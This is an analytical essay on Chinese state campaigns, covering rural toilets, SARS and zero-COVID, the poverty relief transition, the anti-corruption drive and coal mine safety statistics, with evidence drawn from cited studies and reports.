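Lan and colleagues watched this happen in a Henan village that had already replaced its toilets twice, in the 1990s and around 2012. Nearly all the toilets met the national sanitary standard. The village was short of water, so toilets that needed little or none suited it well. But it was also a "Beautiful Village", a state-funded model that officials wanted to make attractive to tourists, and township leaders thought a beautiful village should have flush toilets.

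By the spring of 2020, 240 households had new toilets. The subsidy paid for the toilets but not for sewers, so the township had relied on a nearby park project to build those. The project ran short of money, and the builders left an open ditch in the road. The tanks under the toilets held only 1.5 cubic meters, about a fifth of the volume needed to treat the waste properly, and villagers had to keep emptying them by hand. Many people went on using their old latrines.

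Then, in March 2021, a vice mayor visited the village in secret and was angry about how it looked. The township ordered the village to remove every dry latrine by April 30. Village officials went house to house with hoes, and one old woman locked herself in her latrine until they left. After a few days the township stoped asking for daily demolition figures. Some villagers quietly rebuilt their latrines with plastic boards, and the village officials left them alone.

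One village can't show how common such failures were, but some were much larger. State media reported in early 2021 that villagers in the northeastern city of Shenyang had abandoned more than 50,000 of about 80,000 new toilets.

Building toilets seems like the kind of concrete, countable job that Strauss thinks helped Taiwan's campaign succeed, but toilets also need water, waste disposal and maintenance. These are continuing costs, and Caixin notes that many rural governments, unlike cities, collect no fees to fund sewage treatment. Putting the agriculture ministry in charge instead of the Patriotic Health committee may not have helped either. Lan and colleagues argue that officials came to treat toilets more as part of a village's appearance than as a matter of health.

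### What China built after SARS

The epidemic prevention stations also had trouble covering their running costs. In the 1980s and 1990s the government paid a shrinking share of their budgets, and many came to depend on fees for vaccinations and inspections. Work that brought in no fees, such as tracking outbreaks, suffered.

The respiratory disease SARS reached Beijing in early 2003, and that April the leadership began a nationwide campaign against it. Villages set up roadside checkpoints, universities closed their gates, and local officials took travelers' temperatures. Workers built a thousand-bed hospital at Xiaotangshan, on the edge of Beijing, in about a week, and the army supplied some 1,200 medical staff. The hospital treated 680 patients and closed in less than two months. Mainland China had 5,327 cases in all.

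The government demobilized quickly, but this time it also changed the routine system. Before SARS, reports of infectious disease had mostly passed from county to city to province, and any level could delay them. In 2004 the government introduced an online system in which hospitals enter each case directly, so that disease-control officials in Beijing can see it at once. This system permanently bypasses the chain of local officials that Zhou blames for keeping leaders ignorant. The government also paid for new buildings and laboratories for the centers for disease control, which had begun to replace the old stations shortly before SARS.

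The reporting system is still running and has collected records of dozens of diseases every day for more than twenty years. It still depends on someone entering each case. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the national center learned of the cluster of cases through other channels.

Staffing held up less well than the buildings and computers. The disease-control centers employed about 195,000 people in 2010 and about 188,000 in 2019, while hospitals added millions of workers. Hospitals can earn money from patients, but the centers can't bill anyone for preventing an outbreak, so their share of health staff could shrink without any leader deciding to abandon the work.

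### Staffing and paying for zero-COVID

The campaign against COVID-19 was far larger. In early 2020 the government sent more than 42,000 medical workers to Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei. Wuhan turned stadiums and exhibition halls into 16 temporary hospitals, which took about 12,000 patients with milder illness. The city closed the last of these hospitals on March 10, and the outside staff then went home.

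After that, China tried to stop every outbreak, and emergency measures became routine. Residents' committees, which handle local affairs in each urban neighborhood, did most of the daily work. The government counted about four million community workers in 2020. They guarded gates, checked health codes on people's phones and delivered food to those who could not leave home. Party members, volunteers and officials on loan from other offices helped them, much as Ouyang's tourism bureau had helped with demolitions.

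Testing became routine too. In 2022, as the more contagious omicron variant spread, large cities set up testing booths within a fifteen-minute walk of residents and often required a test every two or three days. Laboratories kept the cost down by testing several people's swabs in one tube, and that June the government capped the price of these pooled tests at 3.5 yuan per person. Even at that price, testing a city of ten million every two days would cost about 6.4 billion yuan a year.

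Beijing told local governments to pay for regular mass testing themselves. Guangdong, one of the richest provinces, reported spending about 71 billion yuan on epidemic control in 2022. Many poorer places had less to spend, and lockdowns and a property slump were reducing their income. Local governments can get through a campaign of a few months by borrowing staff and money, but this one had lasted almost three years.

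In a summary of the sparrow study, VoxDev notes that people in China have compared the zero-sparrow campaign with zero-COVID. The two campaigns had very different purposes, but both had a target of zero, so no local official could safely relax before Beijing did.

The government ended zero-COVID within weeks. On December 7, 2022, it dropped most compulsory testing and let people with mild infections stay at home. It switched off the national travel-tracking app on December 13 and ended quarantine for arriving travelers on January 8. Demand for tests collapsed, leaving cities with thousands of unneeded testing booths, some of which became small fever clinics.

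Much of the equipment had no such second use. Caixin's *China Provincial Audit Finds Covid Facilities Left Abandoned, Unusable* (2023) reports that auditors in Hainan province found equipment and supplies ruined by the weather because they were left outdoors after workers dismantled nine makeshift hospitals. The auditors also found empty testing booths and isolation wards. The abandoned facilities and other resources were worth hundreds of millions of yuan.

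Some of this waste was unavoidable, since a country preparing for an emergency will always buy things it turns out not to need. The shortage of intensive-care beds is harder to excuse. In early December 2022 China had about ten per 100,000 people. Hospitals then added roughly 40,000 within weeks, many by converting other wards, while infections were already spreading. They could have done this more calmly at any time in the previous two years, but local officials had been held responsible for infections, which extra beds did not prevent.

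Some changes were more lasting. In 2021 the government created a national administration for disease control, with more authority than the government's advisory center. In 2024 it set a target of 18 intensive-care beds per 100,000 people by 2027. A revised law on infectious diseases, in force since September 2025, forbids anyone to interfere with the reporting of cases.

### Chikungunya in Guangdong

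In July 2025, an outbreak of chikungunya in the city of Foshan, in Guangdong, tested what the campaigns had left behind. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne viral disease that causes fever and severe joint pain, and people in Foshan had almost no immunity to it. By early August the city had reported more than 7,000 cases.

The response combined the Patriotic Health Campaign with methods from zero-COVID. Neighborhood workers went door to door to look for standing water in flowerpots and buckets, and residents who refused to empty it could face fines. The city flew drones to find water on rooftops and released fish that eat mosquito larvae. Hospitals kept patients under mosquito nets until they tested negative or had stayed for a week. Officials organized this within weeks, so they had clearly kept the lists, local networks and experience needed to reach millions of households.

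Officials had also kept some bad habits. In a few places outside Foshan, they told people arriving from the city to isolate at home, although the disease does not spread directly between people, and then dropped the rule. In Zhanjiang, officials entered a home at night and took blood from two children while their mother was at work, which caused an outcry online.

Reported cases in Guangdong fell from about 2,900 in the last week of July to about 1,400 the week after. The drop is encouraging, but mosquito numbers also depend on the weather, and there was no similar city without the measures to compare against. In September the outbreak grew in neighboring Jiangmen, and by the end of the month the province had recorded more than 16,000 cases.

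Mosquito control is part of the Patriotic Health committees' everyday work. The mosquitoes that spread chikungunya also carry dengue, which has caused outbreaks in Guangdong for decades. Yet Foshan needed an emergency drive to empty standing water from flowerpots, which suggests that the everyday work had been poor. The drive was a fairly easy test of the province's readiness, because chikungunya rarely kills and its spread slows when the weather turns cool.

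## Did the poverty campaign turn into permanent support?

A family that escapes poverty because someone finds factory work can fall back when that person gets sick, so poverty relief depends heavily on what officials do after a campaign. China's leaders allowed for this by keeping government support in place for a five-year transition when Xi Jinping declared victory over extreme poverty in February 2021. In January 2026, the government replaced the transition with a support system meant to be permanent.

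### Finding the poor

Earlier rural drives, such as the New Socialist Countryside, mostly aimed at whole villages. In 2013, on a visit to the village of Shibadong in Hunan, Xi proposed "targeted poverty alleviation", which meant identifying poor families one by one and giving each the help it needed. The next year officials compiled a national register of about 90 million people. In 2015 the leadership promised to lift the 70 million still in poverty out of it by 2020. Wenhua Zongheng's *How Targeted Poverty Alleviation Has Changed the Structure of Rural Governance* (2020) calls this effort campaign-style governance, in contrast to conventional poverty relief, because officials in poor areas organized the rest of their social and economic policy around one goal.

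The poverty line was 2,300 yuan a year at 2010 prices, or roughly 4,000 yuan by 2020. To count as out of poverty, a family also needed enough food and clothing, safe housing, basic medical care and schooling for its children. Alliance magazine puts the line at $1.69 a day in 2021 and compares it with the $2.15 line that the World Bank adopted in 2022. The comparison makes China's line look too low, because only the World Bank's figure is adjusted for purchasing power, and prices are low in Chinese villages. With the same adjustment, China's line was about $2.30 a day at 2011 prices, somewhat above the World Bank's line at the time. It was still a low standard for a country as rich as China had become.

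It was hard to tell which households fell below the poverty line because few farmers have payslips. Tsai's *Campaign-style enforcement* (2026) describes how officials decided in "County H", a mountainous county in the southwest where Tsai did fieldwork from 2016 to 2019. Township and village cadres scored each household on a form with 17 indicators and classed it as poor if it scored below 60. Each poor household then got a card on its door listing its subsidies and the phone number of the official responsible for it. Because a few points could decide whether a household got subsidies, families and their friends in village government had good reason to adjust the answers in the family's favor.

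When the government rechecked the national register in 2015 and 2016, it removed 9.29 million people who did not qualify, roughly one in ten of those listed, and added 8.07 million whom officials had missed. Local officials also did much of the rechecking, so some errors probably remained.

### A command post in County H

In October 2015, County H set up a "Poverty Alleviation Battle Command" under the county party secretary to run its campaign. Twelve young officials on loan from other departments staffed the office. A sand table, like those armies use to plan exercises, stood in the middle of the office with a colored label on each village. Blue meant extreme poverty, red meant poverty, and white meant the work was done.

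The command made it much easier to punish officials who ignored the campaign. Previously, a deputy county chief was in charge of poverty work and could get an uncooperative official disciplined only by sending a written report to the party committee's office. The committee's leaders, who usually met once a month, then had to discuss the case before passing it to the discipline commission. This often gave the official time to lobby or bribe someone to drop the case. A deputy head of the discipline commission sat on the new command, so the command could send cases straight to the commission.

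The provincial transport department sent a senior official to serve as deputy county chief and lead a team of cadres, who had to spend at least 20 days a month on poverty work. As with Mao-era work teams, their home offices still paid their salaries. The department also gave the county 22 million yuan for roads, and the team leader controlled the money. The county had some power over the team because it graded their work, and by an unwritten rule, members who got a good grade after two years at county level were promoted. County leaders sometimes gave team members high marks regardless of their work because they feared losing the funds. Zhou describes local officials protecting one another in much the same way, but in this county the officials sent to supervise also took part.

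Nationally, the government sent more than three million cadres to live and work in villages during the campaign. In *Cooptating the New Elites*, Liu and Liu found that these cadres divided the work with village officials and won over newly influential villagers to help them.

Officials who stayed in their offices also had to take part. In County H, each was responsible for between two and ten poor households, depending on rank, and even schoolteachers had to take at least one. County officials had to visit their households at least 12 times a year. The official and the household signed and fingerprinted a form to confirm each visit, and the household rated the official. A rating of "dissatisfied" meant public criticism, a smaller bonus and no promotion for two years. The official and the household also had to sign before the county could count the household as out of poverty.

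This gave poor families unusual power over officials, but it also made their signatures valuable. Some people told Tsai that officials had offered as much as 5,000 yuan for one, more than a person at the poverty line had to live on for a year. It is hard to know whether the families who were offered money were still poor. Some may have been, while others may have refused to sign because they feared losing their benefits.

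All this produced a lot of paperwork, and in 2017 the national poverty office told local governments to cut down on forms. But some of the new procedures were useful. Zeng (2020), in *Managed Campaign and Bureaucratic Institutions in China*, warns against treating campaigns and bureaucratic institutions as simple opposites, and County H's campaign is evidence for this. It overrode the usual lines of command, yet it also created a staffed office, a schedule of visits and a list of who needed help, all of which could remain in use after 2020.

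### Roads, companies and cows

Much of the campaign's money went to construction and businesses. In *Poverty Alleviation in China*, Boullenois (2020) compared the poverty budgets of eight counties and interviewed ten recipients of business support in a ninth, "X County" in Henan. In 2018, X County had 273 million yuan in special poverty funds, slightly more than it collected in taxes.

Infrastructure received the largest share of the budget in the eight counties, and most of that money went to local roads. In Daozhen county, Guizhou, only 18 of 573 road projects were longer than ten kilometers. Support for industry came second, with more than a quarter of the budget in five of the counties. Only Daozhen spent more than a fifth of its budget on public services, and 86% of that paid for buildings such as schools and health centers.

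These budgets understate direct help to families because they usually leave out social insurance, including the minimum living allowance (*dibao*). Boullenois could track spending on the allowance in only one county, Puding in Guizhou, where it fell between 2015 and 2017. According to The Wire China's *The Trickle-Down Economics in China's Poverty Alleviation Drive* (2021), 18 new companies registered in Puding over the same period to deliver poverty relief. Spending on the allowance should fall as people leave poverty, so these figures don't prove that the county was diverting money from the poor to companies.

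The interviews are more troubling. X County had 126 "employment bases", which were supposed to receive subsidies and loans in return for hiring poor people. Hong, who ran a wood business, told Boullenois that most owners got poor households to sign a document but did not hire them. Hong had hired none and had never received the promised subsidy. The county's only payment was 2,000 yuan for a large sign on the factory wall that said "poverty alleviation employment base".

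A cooperative run by Yue, a township official, did better. The county invested 2.16 million yuan in it over five years. In return, the cooperative had to pay about 200 poor households 1,000 yuan each a year for the next five years, or about 1 million yuan in total. If the county had given the money directly to the households, each would have received 10,800 yuan instead of 5,000. The households also held shares in the cooperative, which might be worth something later. But Yue had put up about 60% of the original capital and made all the decisions.

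Poor people who wanted to start their own businesses received less than 0.2% of X County's industry money in 2018. One of them, Liu, a former driver, used an 8,000 yuan grant and a 50,000 yuan bank loan to expand from three cows to eight and modernize the farm.

It can make sense to support companies, since many poor people can't run a business and a job may last longer than a grant. But the job will last only if the company can eventually manage without support. Several owners in X County said they had paid no tax for years, and some thought government help was sustaining companies that would otherwise have collapsed.

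### Victory and the transition

A county could leave the poverty list once its poverty rate fell below 2%, or 3% in western China. Outside evaluators visited a sample of households to check that officials had not missed poor families or stopped counting them as poor too early. The first two counties left in February 2017, and Guizhou removed the last nine of the 832 listed counties in November 2020, a month before the deadline. In a campaign this large, some counties probably met the target through the kind of false reporting that Tsai found, but poverty had clearly fallen a long way. The removals don't show how much of that fall came from the campaign and how much from economic growth.

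During the transition, Beijing told local leaders to keep their responsibilities, policies, assistance and supervision in place, but it wound down the separate organization. The national poverty office became a rural revitalization agency in 2021, and the government merged that agency into the agriculture ministry in 2023.

Central funding continued after the merger. The Wire China puts the central government's spending on the campaign at almost $21 billion in 2020. According to the Finance Ministry's budget report of March 2026, the central government renamed its transition fund the "normalized assistance fund" and set it at 177 billion yuan (about $26 billion) for 2026, keeping its size roughly stable. National revenue had fallen by 1.7% the year before, so there was some pressure to cut. Five central agencies jointly issued standing rules for the fund, and Gushi county in Henan cites those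 rules in its plan for the year.

| | During the campaign | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Households on the poverty register | Rural households at risk of falling into poverty, whether or not they were on the old register |
| Priority counties | 832 | 160 chosen nationally, plus others chosen by provinces |
| Central funding | Almost $21 billion in 2020 | About $26 billion |
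| Cadres posted to villages | Yes | Yes, under revised rules for selecting them |

Cuts are most likely at the county level. In its main rural policy document for 2026, which Zhejiang Daily (2026) printed in full, the leadership ordered provinces and cities to keep their funding stable but let counties set theirs according to need. It also told officials to stop helping families from the old register who no longer need support. Han Wenxiu, who runs the party's central rural work office, said the government did not want to label people permanently. The rule makes sense because it leaves more for families who have recently become poor, but it also gives a county short of money a reason to decide that its families no longer need support.

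Spending has also moved away from construction in at least one county. Yunyang, in Chongqing, received 54 million yuan from the central fund in 2026. It allocated 56% to industry, 34% to jobs and only 4% to village construction, though the village roads already built will need ongoing repairs.

Village postings continue too, but on less secure funding. In July 2026 the finance bureau of Changzhi, a city in Shanxi, released 9.65 million yuan for 253 villages that city leaders and offices were helping. The city borrowed the money through government bonds. The 32 villages assigned to city leaders got about 94,000 yuan each on average, while the 221 assigned to city offices got 30,000. The notice gives no reason for the difference. The leaders' villages may have been needier, but if they got more because a leader was personally involved, the support is hard to call routine.

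Wang Sangui, who directs a poverty research institute at Renmin University, expects China to move from campaign-style relief to regular, institutionalized support. In the International Poverty Reduction Center in China's *Targeted aid averts relapse into poverty* (2026), Wang says that common prosperity "cannot rely on extraordinary measures". Cheng Guoqiang, also at Renmin, told Zhao (2026), in *Poverty relief transitions to governance*, that preventing poverty was now a permanent part of rural development. The system they described had barely started when they made these comments. The central fund and its rules support their view because they look like routine administration. The village teams fit it less well, since their members are still borrowed from other offices.

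Poverty relief has nevertheless kept more of its funding than most of the campaigns described so far. One likely reason is that Xi has staked his reputation on it. He has repeatedly said that there must be no large-scale return to poverty, and a visible relapse would call into question the victory he declared in 2021. Local officials therefore still have a reason to help families at risk, but also a reason to hide those who have fallen back into poverty.

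### How many families have fallen back?

The agriculture ministry says its monitoring system has identified and helped more than seven million people at risk of poverty. Official accounts disagree about whether that figure covers the whole period since the transition began (IPRCC) or 2025 alone (Xinhua, *China's poverty alleviation achievements continuously consolidated, expanded in 2025*, 2025).

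The longer period is more plausible. Hunan, which has about a twentieth of China's population, added about 69,000 people to its monitoring list in 2025. At the same rate, the whole country would add about 1.4 million people a year, or seven million over five years.

The system is supposed to find people before they become poor again, so the seven million are not a count of people who did. In Hunan, it compares records from 14 government departments and issues a warning when it finds, for example, a large hospital bill. Village officials also go door to door. A high number could mean that many families are in trouble or that officials are good at finding them. The ministry says it has effectively eliminated the risk for these seven million people, but Hunan reports this for only a little over 70% of the households it monitors.

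The village of Jiuguanping, in Hunan, shows why some families will need help indefinitely. It has monitored nine households since the transition began, and five are still at risk. Some are old people living alone on state support of about 630 yuan a month. In another family, both working adults are seriously ill, and its five members each receive about 475 yuan a month. The village removed a sixth household from the at-risk group after giving a public job that pays 7,800 yuan a year to the son of Xiang Mingyu, an 81-year-old farmer. The family also grows tea, but could easily be at risk again if the village stopped paying for the job.

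Official income figures are encouraging. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, reports that more than 30 million formerly poor people have had jobs in each of the past five years, and that incomes in the former poverty counties are growing faster than the national average. But a county's average can rise while some of its families become poorer. Formerly poor households also get more than two-thirds of their income from wages, so many would be vulnerable if jobs in the cities became scarce. The most useful evidence would come from researchers who followed the same households after 2020 without relying on local officials to choose or assess them.

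The companies matter more now that most of the central fund goes to industry and jobs. According to the agriculture ministry, each of the 832 counties has developed two or three leading industries, with a combined output of more than 1.7 trillion yuan. Some have succeeded. Jiuguanping's cooperative planted 15 hectares of vine tea, a local specialty, in 2019, and the village now grows more than 80. But the output figures also include companies that survive on subsidies, like those in X County. In the 2026 policy document, the leadership told officials to put idle project assets back to use and to "adjust" some of the industries they had supported, so it evidently knows that some of the investments have failed. Local governments have a reason to keep subsidized companies open, because closing one would put formerly poor people out of work.

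## Why has the anti-corruption campaign never ended?

Xi Jinping began a campaign against corruption soon after he became party leader in November 2012, and it is still running. It is the main exception to the usual pattern, in which officials mobilize, declare victory and go back to other work. Xi has declared victory twice. *Xi's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Carothers 2021) dates the first "overwhelming victory" to December 2018, yet the party punished almost as many people in 2019 as in 2018, which had set a record. Xi claimed another overwhelming victory at the party congress of October 2022, according to *Xi Jinping's Corruption Quagmire* (Wedeman 2025). Two years later the number of people punished rose by almost half.

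### How many people has the party punished?

The party's discipline commission publishes the number of people punished each year for breaking party or government rules, including many who were not corrupt. That number more than tripled between 2013 and 2018, then stayed near 600,000 for five years before rising again.

| Year | People punished |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 182,000 |
| 2015 | 336,000 |
| 2018 | 621,000 |
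| 2019–2023 | about 604,000 a year |
| 2024 | 889,000 |
| 2025 | 983,000 |
| January–September 2026 | 680,000 |

The number of people punished rose by about 46% in 2024, to 889,000. Sun (2025), in *2024年全国纪检监察机关处分88.9万人* ("889,000 People Punished Nationwide in 2024"), reports the official annual notice, which gives that figure for the whole year. Cao (2026), in *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*, also treats it as a full-year figure, comparing it with the total for 2025. The political scientist Minxin Pei (2025), in *From Purge to Control*, mistakenly labels the 889,000 as the total for January to September and projects 1.185 million for the whole year, nearly twice the number in 2023.

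The annual notice also undermines Pei's conclusion that the campaign now mainly targets ordinary party members. Pei writes that officials' share of those punished fell from about 37% in 2016–2018 to just under 22% in 2024. But using Pei's counting method for earlier years, the notice's figures put the 2024 share at about 31%, hardly less than in 2023. Some of the others punished also had real local power. In 2024 investigators opened cases against 104,000 current or former village party secretaries and village committee heads.

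Pei thinks a new discipline code the party approved in 2023 may have caused the jump in 2024. Another possible cause is a drive against petty corruption. According to Xinhua's *Report highlights China's endeavor in preventing misconduct, corruption* (2024), 628,000 people had been punished since the 2022 congress for misconduct that directly affected the public. Wedeman's breakdown by rank fits this explanation fairly well. Between 2023 and 2024, punishments rose by 51% among the lowest-ranking officials, 37% at township level, 29% at county level and 22% at city level. They also rose by about half at the provincial and ministerial level, but only from 49 people to 73.

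Most penalties are light. By Pei's count, 84% of those punished in 2024 received a penalty such as a warning or a minor demotion, while 8%, about 73,000 people, faced criminal prosecution.

The campaign has not slowed much in 2026. Dong and Sun (2026), in *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人* ("680,000 People Punished in the First Three Quarters"), report that the party punished 680,000 people by the end of September, including 105 of provincial or ministerial rank or above. At that pace the total for the year would be about 907,000, somewhat below the 2025 record. But the pace rose after the first quarter, when the party punished only 183,000 people, according to Caixin's *China Campaign Against Graft Is Targeting More Senior Officials* (2026). The average for the next two quarters was almost 250,000. The party would need to punish about 303,000 people in the last quarter to match 2025.

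### From a campaign to a permanent organization

Most campaigns borrow staff who later return to their regular jobs, but Xi's government built an organization that investigates officials full-time. In March 2018 it created the National Supervisory Commission, which combined the Ministry of Supervision with the government's corruption-prevention bureau and the prosecutors' anti-corruption office. The commission shares its staff and offices with the party's older Central Commission for Discipline Inspection.

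The merger allowed investigators to pursue tens of millions of state employees who were not party members. Carothers describes a village committee member outside the party who had broken a rule without committing a crime. The old system had no suitable penalty, but the commission can impose anything from a warning to dismissal. The Supervision Law, which established the commission, also lets prosecutors use its investigators' findings as evidence in court. Prosecutors could not directly use party inspectors' findings this way.

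Beijing adds pressure by sending inspection teams, which usually spend about two months in a province, ministry, state company or university and sometimes return to check what has changed. Carothers counts 297 central inspections during Xi's first five-year term, 3.6 times as many as in the previous five years. The party does not announce the targets in advance.

These rounds resemble the environmental inspections, but by January 2016 the party also had permanent discipline teams in all 139 central party and state bodies. A ministry therefore still has investigators after the inspection team leaves. The visiting teams remain useful because resident investigators can get too friendly with the people they watch.

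The party has also rewritten its discipline code three times under Xi, in 2015, 2018 and 2023. Pei compares these versions with the 2003 code, issued under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. The section on political discipline, which covers matters such as loyalty and public criticism of the party, grew from 15 articles to 28. The sections on financial integrity and other violations shrank from 103 articles to 61. The number of articles is a crude measure, since one broad rule can replace several narrow ones, but the party has clearly added many political offenses.

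Campaigns continue inside this permanent system. Xinhua's *How the CPC plans to sustain its anti-corruption drive* (2026) describes special campaigns against corruption in football and the grain trade. It also lists the targets of a resolution that the party's Central Committee adopted in October 2026, including bribes that officials collect only years after doing the favor and assets they hold in someone else's name. Xi led the group that drafted the resolution, according to Xinhua's *CPC charts course for tougher action against corruption, stronger self-governance* (2026).

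Eurasia Group analyst Mingda Qiu says in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Huizhong Wu, 2026) that the anti-corruption push "should no longer be treated as a campaign." Qiu is right if a campaign has to be time-limited. However, the new institutions have never operated without Xi, who created them. He will probably win a fourth term as party leader in 2027, so it may be years before anyone learns whether a successor would use them as much.

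### The purge of the military command

The campaign has gone furthest in the armed forces. By Wedeman's count, the authorities had detained, dismissed or demoted 126 senior officers by December 2024. Many of these cases came from a first purge around 2014 and 2015, and Xi appeared to start a second in 2023.

In January 2026 the government announced investigations into two of the most senior generals left, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). Zhang Youxia was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli was chief of its Joint Staff Department. Xinhua reported in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) that the party expelled both on September 21. The charges included disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits Times' *China expels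 two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026), which describes Zhang as a close ally of Xi.

In late October the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior figures from the party. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, notes that only two of the military commission's seven seats were still filled. Xi holds one, and the other belongs to Zhang Shengmin, a general who helps run the military's discipline commission and has just been promoted to the Politburo. Lower down, observers cited in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) think that acting or unconfirmed officers hold many senior posts.

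In the campaign's fourteenth year, Xi purged generals who were his own allies, which is hard to explain as an effort to remove his original rivals. The party charged the generals with both disloyalty and corruption, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more to Xi.

### Why the leadership keeps going

Carothers thinks the leadership has kept the campaign because it is useful for much more than fighting corruption. From January to November 2019, the authorities disciplined more than 99,000 people over corruption in poverty relief. They have also used the campaign to find officials who protected gangs and to reduce risk in the finance industry. In Beijing, they disciplined 1,112 cadres for failing in their duties during the first months of COVID-19. The campaign may also have affected the number of deaths in coal mines.

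To see what inspectors cared about, Carothers sorted the 459 reforms that 30 institutions, mostly provincial governments, reported after one round of inspections in 2018. Just under 30% directly concerned corruption. The others dealt with poor management, weak implementation of party policy and insufficient loyalty. In a later report, the commission that oversees China's state companies even claimed to have cut its outgoing paperwork by 45.4%. The inspected institutions wrote these reports themselves, so the reports are better evidence of what the inspectors criticized than of what changed.

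Pei's account emphasizes political control. It holds that Xi first used the campaign to purge rivals and now uses it to make the whole party obey. Newer rules forbid party members to criticize major policies "recklessly", form personal networks or read banned material in private. In samples of senior and mid-level officials disciplined in 2023–24, Pei found that about 10–25% were accused of breaking these rules.

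This shows that investigators use the new rules, but at least three-quarters of those officials faced only older charges. The timing is mixed too. Annual punishments rose by 85% between 2013 and 2015, before the first new code could have had much effect, and grew no faster afterwards. They fell slightly in the year after the 2018 revision. Only the third revision came just before a sudden jump, and the drive against petty corruption was running at the same time.

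Wedeman thinks the leadership is stuck. He compares the campaign with the American war in Vietnam, where commanders treated a rising body count as progress. The number of senior civilian officials detained each year reached 47 in 2015, then fell, but rose again to 40 in 2022 and 59 in 2024. Xi's own appointments had not solved the problem, since of 210 officials his leadership promoted to senior rank and later charged with corruption, 134 were already corrupt when they were promoted.

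In 2025, the researchers Xi, Yao and Zhang took a different approach, modeling when leaders switch from tolerating corruption to punishing it. An invented example shows why they might switch. Suppose an official's projects bring the leadership 100 units of benefit and the official's corruption does it 60 units of harm. The leadership is better off keeping the official. If growth slows and the benefit falls to 50, or if the official's network becomes a political threat and the harm rises to 110, punishment becomes the better choice.

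A leader may find it harder to return to tolerance than to abandon it. Pei points out that people whom Xi has purged, and their supporters, have strong reasons to seek revenge, so a leader who relaxes takes a personal risk. If that risk counts as a further 30 against tolerance in the example, the projects would have to be worth more than 90, instead of 60, before the leader would tolerate the official again. A campaign could then continue long after the conditions that started it had gone.

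If corruption fell sharply, Xi could, on Wedeman's account, finally claim a real victory and stop the campaign. Carothers and Pei give reasons to expect it to continue anyway, because the leadership would still want a way to enforce its policies and punish disobedience. Those reasons seem to better explain why the campaign has lasted so far, given how much of the inspectors' work has little to do with bribery. Wedeman's account still helps explain why the investigators never run out of corrupt officials to catch.

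### Has sustained effort reduced corruption?

The party has certainly sustained its effort, but the number of people punished can't show whether the campaign has kept reducing corruption. Suppose a province has 1,000 corrupt officials and investigators catch 5% of them in a year, or 50 people. If the number of corrupt officials later falls by half but investigators catch 15% of them, they punish 75. The total can also rise because the party has banned more things. So the record numbers of 2024 and 2025 don't prove that the campaign is working or that it is failing.

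Wedeman has better evidence, from cases in which the authorities reported when an official became corrupt. Among about 3,000 mid-level and senior offenders, roughly three-quarters of those in leading county and department posts had become corrupt before 2013 and continued after the crackdown began. Among nearly 16,000 low-ranking offenders, more than half of those charged in recent years had become corrupt during the crackdown.

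Established offenders may carry on partly because stopping does not make them safe. A power plant can pass its next inspection by switching on its scrubber, but a mayor who stops taking bribes can still go to prison for the ones he already took. A crackdown therefore gives honest officials a stronger reason to stay honest than it gives corrupt officials to reform.

Wedeman also finds that the officials caught in 2023 had been corrupt for much longer than those caught in 2013, and infers that the risk of being caught has fallen.

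| Average years between first offense and capture | Caught in 2013 | Caught in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Township level and below | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| County level | 8.2 | 14.1 |
| City level | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| Provincial or ministerial level | 10.1 | 22.7 |

This inference is doubtful because successful deterrence could produce the same increase. Suppose no official turned corrupt after 2012 and investigators caught the same share of the remaining offenders every year. Corruption would shrink, but the average offender caught in 2023 would have been corrupt for ten years longer than the average offender caught in 2013.

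At the city level, the actual increase was close to ten years, so a lack of new offenders could explain nearly all of it. But few people who became corrupt after 2012 would have reached such senior posts by 2023 anyway. At lower levels, the increase was only four to six years, which suggests that newcomers kept replacing some of the officials who were caught. Wedeman's data on when low-ranking offenders started also show this. The campaign has not stopped people from becoming corrupt, but these data can't show whether fewer do so than before.

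Wedeman then estimates how much of the government is affected. The government has five levels from the province down to the village. If 3% of officials at each level were corrupt, the chance that a single chain of command was clean would be 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86%. If the party catches only one offender in five each year, the share of corrupt officials is 15% and the chance falls to 44%.

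The result depends heavily on the 3%, which roughly matches an average of 197,000 officials punished each year among 7 million employees of state agencies. Wedeman puts the number of public functionaries of all kinds at about 40 million, which would lower the rate to 0.5%. The chance of a clean chain would then be about 88%, even if four out of five offenders escape each year. The calculation also treats each level as independent, although a corrupt provincial leader will probably promote corrupt subordinates.

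Better evidence would come from outside the discipline system, such as from companies reporting anonymously how often they had to pay bribes. If the same companies answered every few years, their answers could show a decline in bribery even while the number of punishments rose.

### Does fear make officials passive?

Officials who fear investigation may take fewer bribes, but they may also make fewer decisions. Approving an unusual land sale creates a record that someone can question ten years later, so it is usually safer to leave the application unanswered.

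Wedeman doubts that the crackdown has "paralyzed" officials, since so many kept taking bribes. But an official can accept money from an old friend and still refuse to sign anything unusual for a stranger. Wedeman's data also leave out honest officials who avoid decisions because they fear a false accusation.

The leadership evidently worries about passivity among officials. The 2018 discipline code penalizes those who passively resist party policy or fail to carry it out fully, and analysts told the Associated Press in October 2026 that the anti-corruption drive now also targets officials who underperform. The campaign may not have caused this passivity, though, since the Qianlong emperor was already complaining in 1768 about officials who stayed passive to avoid trouble.

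Punishing inaction as well as corruption may also push officials toward work that is visible and safe, like painting the roadside houses in Xi county.

Researchers could test for passivity by applying Karplus and Wu's method to the number of projects officials approve. A fall in approvals would still be hard to interpret, because some of the missing projects would have needed a bribe to get approved.

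## How did coal mines become safer, by campaigns or by steady regulation?

In 2002, accidents in China's coal mines killed 6,995 people by the official count. In 2025 they killed about 220, although the mines produced roughly three times as much coal. Coal mining is one of the best tests of whether the state can keep preventing accidents while companies profit from taking risks.

| Year | Deaths in coal mines | Deaths per million tons of coal |
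|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 6,995 | 4.94 |
| 2012 | 1,384 | 0.374 |
| 2018 | 333 | 0.093 |
| 2020 | 225 | 0.059 |
| 2021 | 178 | 0.044 |
| 2023 | about 440 | 0.094 |
| 2025 | about 220 | 0.045 |

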